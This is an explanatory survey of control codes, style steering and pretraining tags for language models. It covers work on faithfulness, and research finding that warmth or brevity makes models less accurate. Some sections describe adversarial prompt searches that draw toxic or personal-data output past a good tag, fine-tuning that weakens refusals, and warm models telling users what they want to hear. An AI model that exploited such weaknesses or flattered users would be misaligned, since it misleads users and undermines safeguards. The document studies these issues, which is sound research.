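The prediction score is the share of words in a sentence that count as unsupported by the table. It uses two models. One predicts the sentence from the table, and the other predicts it only from how such sentences usually go. A word counts as unsupported if the first model predicts a different word and the second gives the actual word a higher probability than the first does.

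Suppose a table lists a person's profession but no nationality, and the sentence calls the person "a french writer". After "a", the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability and "french" a low one. The model without the table gives some probability to every nationality, so "french" is more likely under that model and counts as unsupported.

The two scores can differ widely. One sentence reads "ozren nedoklan was a yugoslav footballer and manager", but the table has no field for his occupation and doesn't mention Yugoslavia. If only his name matches, the overlap score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The prediction score is 0 because a model can infer the rest from his clubs and his years as a manager, which the table lists.

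Filippova used the scores to sort the sentences into five groups and put each sentence's group tag in front of its table. For tables without a nationality, suppose that half of the sentences state one anyway, and that 4% of the sentences stating one fall into the lowest group and 36% into the highest. If each group holds a fifth of all sentences for such tables, then by Bayes' rule the model should state a nationality 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.2 = 10% of the time with the lowest tag and 90% with the highest. In the example Filippova prints, the amount of unsupported information also increases from the lowest tag to the highest.

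Human raters judged 200 outputs from each version.

| Version | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table facts covered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 41.0 |
| Overlap tags | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 36.5 |
| Prediction tags | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 36.1 |

"Mostly faithful" text often included a plausible inference, such as calling someone French because the table gives Paris as the birthplace. With the overlap tags, the model made fewer such inferences but covered somewhat fewer facts. With the prediction tags, it made more inferences than with the overlap tags and covered as many facts as the untagged model.

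BLEU fell by more than four points in both cases, probably because the reference sentences contain unsupported facts, which the tagged models had learned to leave out.

A shorter sentence leaves less room for invented facts, so a code that controls only length might produce part of the same gain. Filippova discusses this possibility but didn't test it, and the paper doesn't give the average length of the untagged model's sentences. The coverage figures do show that the prediction tags did more than make the model leave out facts.

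Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data worked much worse, with BLEU dropping to 31.9 and the model leaving out more of the expected content. Tags let a model learn to write from the noisy sentences without reproducing their noise when it generates text. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) describes a later system that applies the same idea to graphs of facts, using labels from a pretrained scoring model.

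### Three codes for a chatbot with a source

*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) applied codes to a chatbot that should only pass on what a document says. The data came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one person could consult Wikipedia and marked the passage (the "evidence") behind each reply. People also added opinions and anecdotes. In the training data, 44% of these replies were in the first person, and a classifier judged that the evidence implied only 23% of all the replies.

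Each training reply received three codes:

- The voice code records whether the reply contains a word like "I" or "my", according to a word list.
- The overlap code is high, medium or low, depending on what share of the reply's words occur in the evidence. Each value covers a third of the replies.
- The entailment code records whether the classifier judges that the evidence implies the reply.

When generating, the chatbot always received the codes for no first person, high overlap and entailment.

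In one example, a user says they are a redhead and had a tough time growing up. The evidence is that red (or ginger) hair occurs naturally in 1–2% of people. The replies below come from T5, a pretrained model from Google. The last column shows how many of each reply's words also occur in the evidence.

| Codes | Reply | Words in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claims to love red hair, which is "so common in 1-2% of the human population" | 8 of 13 |
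| High overlap | Claims to have red hair, "which occurs naturally in 1-2% of the human population" | 10 of 14 |
| Entailment | "yea, it only occurs naturally in 1-2% of the human population." | 8 of 11 |
| No first person | "red hair occurs naturally in 1-2% of the human population" | 10 of 10 |
| All three | The same sentence | 10 of 10 |

With the high-overlap code alone, the chatbot used more words from the evidence and also claimed to have red hair. With all three codes, it copied the evidence except for the brackets. It invented nothing, but it also did not respond to what the user had said about growing up.

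Rashkin and colleagues compared the codes with resampling, in which the chatbot generated up to ten replies, stopping when one met all three criteria. The three columns on the right show average human ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 100 replies per version.

| T5 version | No first person | Words in the evidence | Entailed | Faithful | Objective | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 51.1% | 64.0% | 45.1% | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
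| Codes | 99.7% | 84.3% | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 77.5% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Both | 99.8% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The automatic scores use the same measures as the training labels, so human ratings are better evidence. The human ratings confirm a large gain in faithfulness and a small but significant loss of relevance. Every version in the table scored 4.99 or 5.00 for fluency, so these ratings can't show whether the versions differ in fluency.

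The codes worked even though they describe a relation between input and output, the kind of attribute that See and colleagues' model had failed to learn from its relatedness code. T5 was a much stronger model, and the task may also be easier, since the words that the codes should favour are already in the input.

### Factual support or copying

An exact copy of the evidence satisfies all three codes, unless the evidence is in the first person. A model could therefore score very well even if all it had learned about factual support was to reuse the evidence's words.

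Some of Rashkin and colleagues' own results point that way. In a test of one code at a time, the high-overlap code raised the share of words taken from the evidence from 63.9% to 76.1%. The entailment code, which was meant to capture meaning, raised it to 77.7%. People took an average of 43% of their words from the evidence, so T5 copied more than people did even without codes.

Copying sometimes prevents a mistake. Asked whether curry is a spice or a dish, T5 without codes called it a spice and then, in the next sentence, a term for a number of dishes. With codes, it gave only the correct part. In another conversation, a user asked when a chemist had made Chanel's No. 5 perfume. T5 answered "he was making it in the 1920s" without codes, but with them it repeated all 27 words of the evidence, about flappers and the liberated spirit of the decade, a reply that Rashkin and colleagues call "too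 extractive".

A model can reuse words from the evidence and still answer incorrectly. A user asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill that bears his name, and the evidence credited Michael Boehm. GPT-2 with control codes replied "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

Two later papers tested the codes again and measured copying. In *FaithDial* (2022), human judges found unsupported content in 55.8% of T5's replies without codes and 44.2% with them. The score for cooperating with the user fell from 2.97 to 1.97, and the score for putting the evidence in new words fell from 1.95 to 0.92. The scale is supposed to run from 1 to 4, so something is wrong with the 0.92, but the drop agrees with the other results.

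*Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) used the overlap and entailment codes with Flan-T5, a newer version of T5. Three graduate students marked whether the source supported each reply. They also scored each reply 1 for substantial copying or 2 for a real paraphrase, so an average of 1.19 means 19% of the judgements were "paraphrase".

| Conversations | Codes | Supported by the source | Paraphrased |
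|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia topics | No | 72.3% | 19% |
| Wikipedia topics | Yes | 85.5% | 12% |
| Customer service | No | 89.7% | 71% |
| Customer service | Yes | 94.7% | 42% |

In customer service, the codes raised support by 5 points and lowered paraphrase by 29. A developer might accept that where wrong answers have serious consequences, but the chatbot would sound more like its source help page.

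*Faithful or Extractive* (2021) argues that summarisation systems should be compared at the same level of copying, because any system can become more faithful by copying more of the source. Compared this way, several methods that had seemed to improve faithfulness did not consistently beat a simple baseline.

Rashkin and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to such a comparison. They trained T5 without codes on only the 12,000 or so human replies that met all three criteria. This model took 85.6% of its words from the evidence, and the classifier judged 91.9% of its replies to be entailed. The model with codes reached 84.3% and 89.0%. At about the same level of copying, the codes had no advantage, although nobody rated the filtered model's replies by hand. Filtering had failed for Filippova, whose network had no pretraining and probably needed the extra examples more. Unlike the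 filtered model, the model with codes can also write in other styles.

Better training texts can make replies more faithful without more copying. For *FaithDial*, workers took about 5,600 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia, and edited 84.7% of that speaker's replies to remove unsupported content while keeping them conversational. A plain T5 trained on the result produced unsupported content in 23.2% of its replies, and its scores for cooperation and new wording rose to 3.63 and 2.43. Adding the codes lowered that share only to 20.8% and cut the score for new wording to 1.42. The codes therefore seem most useful when cleaning the data is too expensive.

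### Content errors beside style accuracy

Conversely, a style code might make the output less faithful to the source. Tsai and colleagues studied an assistant that must express given items, such as a restaurant's name and city, in a requested style. They replaced the values with placeholders and counted missing, repeated and invented placeholders as slot errors. Without a style code, the slot error rate was 1.0%.

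| Style | Accuracy, codes | Slot errors, codes | Accuracy, weighted decoding | Slot errors, weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 70.0% | 0.9% | 42.5% | 2.1% |
| Negative | 7.5% | 1.2% | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| Positive | 17.5% | 0.9% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| Empathetic | 21.5% | 0.9% | 31.0% | 1.7% |

Weighted decoding roughly doubled the slot error rate, while the control codes hardly changed it. In three of the four rows, that may be because the codes hardly changed the style either. But codes for length, pronouns and rare words worked 80% to 99.9% of the time, and their slot error rates were also between 0.9% and 1.2%.

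Human judges in Tsai and colleagues' study found far more problems. They read 40 outputs per style for three of the styles and found dropped values in 15% to 22.5% of those written with codes and 19% to 27.5% of those written with weighted decoding. In addition, 12.5% to 30% of the outputs included content that was not in the input. Requests for positive sentiment produced the most invented content with both methods. The judges did not rate outputs without a style, so it is unclear how many of these problems the styles caused.

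A slot error rate doesn't count most invented content. When the input contained only a restaurant's name and city, the model with the "long" code added that the place "serves Taiwanese dishes", which counts as zero slot errors. The model without a code also made up a cuisine ("serves curry"), while the model with the "short" code mentioned none. Asking for more text than the facts can fill makes invention more likely, and a shorter length can prevent it.

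In some styles, the words that convey the style are also claims. In the positive style, "a house" with a certain rating became "a nice house". If the rating was poor, the style made the sentence false, even though the sentence contained both placeholders.

*Controllable Text Generation with Focused Variation* (Shu, Papangelis and colleagues, 2020) presents a network that writes restaurant descriptions in five personalities, such as "agreeable" and "extravert". The network has two codebooks, or sets of learned vectors, one for ways of expressing the content and one for ways of expressing the personality. To write a description, it draws a vector from each codebook, favouring those that went with the same request in training, and combines them with a direct encoding of the request. It is also trained to recover the facts and the personality from its own output.

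| Version | Requested facts included | Personality score |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 100% |
| Codebooks only, no direct encoding | 79.9% | 100% |
| Direct encoding only, no codebooks | 74.8% | 99.6% |

The personality score combines precision and recall, as judged by a classifier. All three versions score almost perfectly, but two of them leave out a fifth or a quarter of the facts, a difference that style accuracy alone would not show.

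The full network shows that adding a style need not make a model lose facts. Raters also found its text almost as natural as the reference texts (2.81 against 2.90 out of 3). But these personalities consist largely of stock phrases such as "you know" and "let's see what we can find", which can be added around a fact without changing it. The facts were again placeholders, so the network could omit a price but could not state a wrong one.

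### Warmth, brevity and Shakespeare

Current models answer from their own knowledge as well as from a given source, so a style can also affect whether their answers are true. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained each model on the result. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) reports that the final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

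The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and about 11 when the user stated a false belief.

Two further experiments make it likely that the warmth itself was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. They also used the system prompt to ask the same two models for warmth, a method closer to a control code. Errors rose again, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after training.

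A style request can reduce accuracy even when it doesn't ask for an emotional tone. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, gave 17 models either a neutral system prompt or one asking for brief answers. Some questions rested on a false premise, such as one taken from a satirical website. The request for brevity made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a model needs room to explain why a premise is wrong. A short answer to "Which country plans to send troops?" just names a country and leaves the premise uncorrected. Brevity helped accuracy in Tsai and colleagues' restaurant example, where it left out an invented cuisine, but here it can leave out the correction.

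The largest losses come from methods that impose a style by changing a model's internal values. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) made an older 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write like Shakespeare or like the classical Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They then asked it questions that invite common misconceptions.

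| Method | Shakespeare: style | Shakespeare: true and informative | Chinese novel: style | Chinese novel: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 39% | 24% | 8% | 60% |
| ITI | 99% | 19% | 98% | 10% |
| DRESS | 98% | 33% | 99% | 31% |
| StyliTruth (their own) | 98% | 39% | 91% | 50% |

In the Chinese test, the method that barely changed the style gave the most true and informative answers, which suggests that the other methods' stronger style changes made their answers much less true and informative. The Shakespeare test doesn't show this pattern, and the table has no results for the unedited model, so the size of the loss is uncertain. All the unrounded truth scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that there were only 72 questions, in which case StyliTruth's lead over DRESS on Shakespeare would be four answers.

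Shen and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words, respond to both style and truth. Pushing those heads towards Shakespeare's style also moves the model along the direction that separates true answers from false ones. StyliTruth removes the overlap between the style and truth directions, then pushes the model towards both. Without this separation, the Chinese truth score was 32% instead of 50%.

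Xu and Sheng (2026) report in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* that changing a single internal direction gave strong control of style in more than a dozen models and preserved their core capabilities. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors in conversation even though they kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. Tests of general ability can therefore miss a loss of accuracy in conversation.

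Another approach is to keep the facts away from the style control. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) describes a customer-service system that takes details such as order numbers and product names out of the input, generates the reply in the requested tone, and then puts the details back. This resembles Tsai and colleagues' placeholders and has the same limit, since protecting these details can't stop an empathetic reply from promising an unapproved refund.

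## Quality and source tags in pretraining

Filippova's tags let a network learn from unreliable sentences without imitating their invented facts. Developers can use the same idea in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict billions of words of general text. Some of that text is abusive, private or badly written, and a model trained on it without tags learns to write similar text. With quality tags, developers label text as wanted or unwanted, train the model on both kinds, and then request only the wanted kind.

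### A tag for every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They had three separate goals, and for each one a program scored every sentence, or every line of code:

- For toxicity, the score was a classifier's probability that the sentence was toxic.
- For personal data, it was the number of names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character.
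- For code, it was the number of violations of Python's official style guide per character.

Each sentence or line then received a "good" or "bad" tag. One item of personal data, one style violation, or a toxicity probability above about 0.06% was enough for a bad tag. With tagging, the toxicity limit can be this strict because the model still learns vocabulary and facts from harmless sentences tagged "bad".

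CTRL's source codes came at the start of a long stretch of text. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better, which makes sense because an otherwise polite page can contain one insult.

They generated text by starting with the good tag and setting the bad tag's probability to zero. For toxicity and personal data, they also blocked further good tags. The samples therefore had only one tag, at the front, although nearly every training sentence had its own. The samples were at most 128 tokens long, so it is unclear whether the tag's effect would last through a long document.

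The experiments compared tagging with four other methods. Filtering discarded documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the words in low-scoring sentences. The other two methods gave higher-scoring sentences more weight. Reward-weighted regression based the weight on the score itself, while advantage-weighted regression based it on how far the score exceeded a predicted score.

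### What the tags achieved and what they cost

The generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags. Tagging also offered one of the best trade-offs for the other two goals, although filtering produced code with fewer style violations. As in several earlier studies, though, the same programs supplied the tags and scored the output.

To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues trained the toxicity and personal-data models further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table shows the average scores.

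| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tags | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Most of these averages vary by 0.4 to 1 point between repeated runs, so the tags didn't clearly lower them, and filtering lowered them only slightly. Filtering did worse on another measure, the difference between a model's output probabilities and those of GPT-3, a much larger model. For personal data and code, it did worst of all the methods. But this measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, so a large difference doesn't necessarily mean a loss of ability.

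The exception was programming, where the model with tags solved fewer problems than the ordinary one. When each model had 100 attempts per problem, only filtering closed the gap.

The tags also worked better the earlier they came. With tags throughout pretraining, the output contained roughly one item of personal data per 770 characters. When tagging started halfway through, the figure was one per 560 characters, and when it covered only about the last tenth, one per 430. (For that last case the paper prints 3.3 billion tokens, apparently a slip for 330 million.)

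### When the prompt pulls the other way

A prompt that resembles unwanted text can lead a model to produce more of it, even when the prompt follows a good tag. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, then write more using the most successful ones as examples. They always gave the target model the good tag before the prompt.

The tag was fairly robust for toxicity. The worst prompts in the search, all direct insults, led to an average toxicity of 0.96 with the ordinary model and 0.16 with the tagged one. Unlikelihood training was even more robust for toxicity but was the least robust method for personal data.

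The prompt that drew the most personal data from the tagged model was a list of invented email addresses beginning "name@aol.com, name2@aol.com". The continuations contained one item per 17 characters, about what simply continuing the list would produce. They may not have revealed any real addresses, since the detector also counts ones like "name6@aol.com". The ordinary model's worst prompt, "Twitter:", produced one item per 28 characters. The tagged model still produced much less personal data on average across all prompts.

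Bad output increased for every method over ten rounds of this search, with no sign of levelling off. A good tag is therefore not enough protection against someone who can try many prompts.

### Web addresses as free tags

Quality tags require a program to score the whole training set, but most web text already comes with a web address. CTRL had used these addresses to steer its output, while Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used them mainly to make training more efficient. They put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document, and left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

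After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with web addresses averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gain also appeared with other model sizes and other collections of web text.

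Replacing every address with a random string gave the same 56.7%. The model apparently benefits from information about which documents share a source, even when the address itself is meaningless.

The meaning of the address does matter when it is used for steering. On common-sense questions without solved examples in the prompt, accuracy was 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the output less toxic. Doing so had some effect even on the ordinary model, presumably because web pages often mention addresses in their text.

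The gain in efficiency may depend on the experimental setup. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce it with different data and tests. Their model with web addresses dropped at the end of training scored 46.7%, the same as their ordinary model. When they instead left 10% of documents untagged throughout training, full web addresses raised the score to 47.8% with five solved examples in the prompt, but the gain without examples was only 0.2 points.

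They also tried tags for topic and format. These did not improve the test scores, but they steered the output well, especially with guidance, the method that exaggerates a code's effect. The topic tag also changed the facts the model stated. With tags for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and a guidance strength of 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". At a strength of 4, it wrote that he was assassinated because he wore too much jewelry.

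Some tags speed up training and others don't, possibly because they differ in how finely they sort documents. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a quality score with three values gave no gain when placed before the text, while a score with about 25 values did nearly as well as full URLs. A tag with three values can carry at most 1.6 bits about a document, compared with 4.7 bits for one with 26. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the topic and format tags had 576 combinations and still didn't help.

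### When the tag is missing

Most users of a finished model will not supply a tag. Gao and colleagues tested a model that had seen addresses through to the end of training. Without an address in the prompt, it scored 50.3% on average, compared with 55.7% for the ordinary model. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged for a similar reason, which slightly improved the model's predictions of GPT-3's text.

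Unfamiliarity is one explanation, since a model that has always seen a tag has little practice without one. A tag can also discourage the model from learning to recognise the kind of text for itself. Without a tag, an ideal model weighs its predictions for each kind of text by how likely that kind is:

p(next word | text) = Σⱼ p(next word | text, j) × p(j | text)

Here j stands for the possible tags. As in the earlier film example, a tag helps most when the prompt is too short to reveal the kind of text.

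In that example, if earlier sentences made the formal register 95% likely, a model without tags could give "excellent" a probability of 0.29, almost the 0.30 it has with the formal tag. A model that has always relied on the tag may have learned how each register is worded, but not how to tell from the text which one applies. Without the tag, it might still give "excellent" a probability of 0.20, as if both registers were equally likely.

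Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial languages, where they knew the correct answer. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined the grammar of each text, so there were 32 possible grammars. A tag revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half the training texts carried the tag, and the other half had blanks in its place.

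The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a text without a tag and checked whether the completed text was grammatical.

| Choices revealed in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 20% | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 0% | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

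Training with detailed tags badly hurt performance when prompts had five tokens. With 25-token prompts, tags that revealed one or three choices improved performance modestly, while the full tag barely improved it.

Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal values. After five tokens, the classifiers were about as accurate as guessing for the models with three or five choices revealed, but clearly better for the model trained without tags. By 50 tokens, this difference had mostly disappeared. These results support the idea that detailed tags made the models worse at recognising the grammar from little text.

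The fall from 81% to 0% probably exaggerates the harm. Without tags, all four models predicted the next token about equally well, even near the start of a text. If their probabilities were that similar, randomly drawn completions should have been grammatical about equally often. The models may have always chosen the most probable token, in which case a tiny difference in probability can decide whether a text is correct. The 20% in the first column is also consistent with this, because its standard deviation is 40 points, which is what five runs would give if one was always right and the other four always wrong.

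Tags have hurt performance much less on real text. In Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's tests without solved examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses scored 46.9%, and the one trained without tags scored 46.7%. The model with topic tags scored 46.3%, and the one with quality tags scored 45.8%. The prompts were short, so these results fit the theory that tags help less when the prompt reveals little, but most of the differences are too small to prove it.

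Putting the tag after the text keeps the model from relying on it, because the model has to predict the tag from the text. However, a tag placed there can't steer the text before it. In *Beyond URLs*, open-ended topic and format labels placed after the text reduced the training data needed by about 20%, compared with 40% for the best tags placed in front.

### Warning tags for harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a tag to filter out harmful output rather than to request a kind of text. They inserted a warning token at random places in harmful training texts, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and never in safe texts. During generation, a search method called SafeBeam extends several candidate texts at once, checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token next, and discards the half of the candidates for which that token is most likely.

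This works because the warning token's probability depends on whether the text looks harmful:

P(warning next | text) ≈ 0.05 × P(harmful | text)

If a candidate looks 60% likely to be harmful, the warning token has a probability of about 3%. The model therefore acts as its own classifier. But SafeBeam only compares candidates with one another, so if all of them are harmful, it keeps the less harmful half.

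Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then gave them ordinary safety training. All the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Differences between them appeared after a little more training on maths problems, which is known to weaken refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest texts only | 43.8% |
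| Plus harmful texts rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The tag and SafeBeam together account for the last 11.6 points, and the other additions account for the rest. The paper also reports a success rate of about 30% when the tag was added only in later training, and concludes that the tag needs to be part of pretraining. But that model had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons. Tagging late also lowered the rate by about 9 points from the 38.8% for unfiltered data. The comparison therefore overstates the advantage of tagging early.

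In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing more directly and found that no single tag schedule suited every way of using the model. They started all these measures at the beginning of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it, using only safe text until then. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning usually worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. With ordinary decoding, which doesn't use the tag, a later start often gave safer models. A later start was also better for prompts optimised to break the model's refusals, even with SafeBeam.

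### Tagging or filtering

Developers use filtering as an alternative to tagging. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text and then added separate safety training.

The main argument for tagging is that a model may need to see unwanted text to handle it well. In the table above, training on only the safest texts made the model easier to misuse. The 5-point gap is small, given that each result seems to come from a single training run, but Sam and colleagues also found that models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any further training.

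Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. In Sam and colleagues' study, the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model whose training included rewritten and tagged material from the start. The models' averages over seven tests differed by only 1.1 points, so the loss was concentrated in a few areas. Some of the trivia gain may come from the rewritten texts rather than the tags.

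The main argument for filtering is that a model trained with tags still has the unwanted ability. Conditional training even teaches it to produce bad text when given the bad tag. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block that tag, but anyone who downloads the model can remove the block. Filtering is therefore the better choice for knowledge that nobody should be able to get out of a public model.

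Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data. Removing single tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and further training could still teach the filtered models how to respond to medical requests.

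That last result does not necessarily contradict Maini and colleagues' claim that a model must be trained on harmful text to learn to refuse harmful requests, because the studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model lacked knowledge of a subject, while Maini and colleagues tested whether a model complied with harmful requests. A model can comply with a request and still lack the knowledge to be of much help.

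Both methods also depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. In *DETER* (2026), 15% of medical documents would have passed a filter set to the best balance between missed documents and wrongly removed ones. *DETER* warns that even a few such documents quickly improve a model's grasp of the subject. With tags, a harmful text that the classifier misses gets the good tag, or no warning, so the model learns it as an example of what to write. When the classifier flags a harmless text, a filter removes it, while a tag lets the model keep learning from it.

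## Style control in instruction-tuned models

Most people who use a chatbot control its style by writing a request, such as "make this less formal", because they can't choose among a developer's tags. The chatbot runs on an instruction-tuned model, which is a language model trained further to follow requests. The request replaces the code c in p(x|c). Users can ask for any attribute, including one that no developer thought of, but the model may never have learned what that request should change.

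A plain request works about as well as a trained tag for choosing between "du" and "Sie". Studies from 2026 tested more difficult requests, such as a degree of formality, an exact phrase, the style of a particular person, or a fixed proportion over many outputs.

### Asking for a degree of formality

Cheng and colleagues borrow two definitions from control theory. The reachable set of a conversation's opening contains every value that at least one user input can produce from that opening. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every opening:

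controllable set = R(opening 1) ∩ R(opening 2) ∩ …

Here R is the reachable set and ∩ keeps only the values that both sides share. In practice, a value belongs to the set if at least a share 1 − α of the openings can reach it. Suppose the user asks for sentences of different lengths. If three of four openings can lead to a five-word sentence, a length of five belongs to the set for α = 0.25 but not for α = 0.1.

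To estimate this set, one samples k openings and keeps the values that all of them reach. The number of openings must satisfy

k ≥ log(ε × δ) / log(1 − α)

where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample of openings and ε limits how much of the estimated set may be wrong. With α at 10% and the other two at 5%, k is 57. Each opening needs at least the 104 outputs from the earlier example with ten levels of formality, so a proper test takes about 6,000 outputs or more.

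The formality test used three small models from 2025: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). The simulated user asked for a story with a formality between 0 and 1, and a classifier scored the result. The model then received a fixed reply with the requested and produced values and whether the story was too formal or too informal. This continued for five turns. A story counted as a hit if its score was within 0.1 of a value.

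Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns of feedback, and all of them tended towards formal writing. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 became fully controllable, but SmolLM3 did not. Examples alone improved control more than five turns of feedback alone for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but less for SmolLM3. Feedback often made a model overshoot. When told that a story was too formal, it would then write too informally.

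The controllable set includes every value that some request leads to, so a model could be fully controllable even if its formality varied widely and had nothing to do with the requested number. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the average distance between the requested and produced values. For Qwen3 with five examples, the median distance was 0.09, the lowest of the three models.

Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality scale grew steadily with size, although the correlation between requested and produced values levelled off at around 8 billion. Without examples, even the largest model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, which is about the same error as always writing at 0.5. Stories with random formality would miss by 0.33.

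Part of this failure comes from the request, because a formality of 0.3 is defined only on one classifier's scale, and a model that has never seen the scale has to guess. Conditional training on the classifier's labels would teach the model the scale, and five examples apparently taught two of the models enough to cover the range. The results therefore leave open whether these models can write slightly informal prose when asked in words. Gemma 3 had almost no trouble with requests that need no such scale, such as an even number or a string of a given length.

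### From a broad style to an exact phrase

Words can also be more or less specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that sets the same kind of goal at three levels.

| Level | Language | Sentiment | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | More redundancy | Enthusiasm | Autonomy |
| How to express it | Restate a point at once in other words | Celebratory emphasis | Self-directed choices |
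| In which concrete form | Include "(i.e.," | Include "hooray" | Include "self-authored" |

Each of the nine combinations has eight such goals, each with 30 test questions. Xu and colleagues tested three models from 2024: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They compared written requests with three methods that shift a model's internal values along a direction representing the goal. DiffMean uses the difference between the average values for texts with and without the attribute, PCA uses the main axis along which the values vary, and RePS learns a direction from pairs of better and worse answers.

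GPT-4.1 mini scored how well each answer expressed the goal, from 0 to 4. The figures below are averages over the three models and the three kinds of goal.

| Method | What | How | Concrete form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Request | 2.57 | 2.83 | 2.66 |
| Request with three examples | 2.82 | 3.15 | 2.90 |
| PCA | 1.65 | 1.46 | 0.08 |
| DiffMean | 2.78 | 2.74 | 0.12 |
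| RePS | 2.97 | 2.84 | 1.40 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often weakens at the finest level. Their results show this for methods that change the model's internal values, but plain requests worked about as well for an exact phrase as for a broad style. Compared with the uncontrolled model, a plain request added 1.8 points at the broadest level and 2.6 at the finest. The gain was larger at the finest level because models almost never write a word like "hooray" unless asked.

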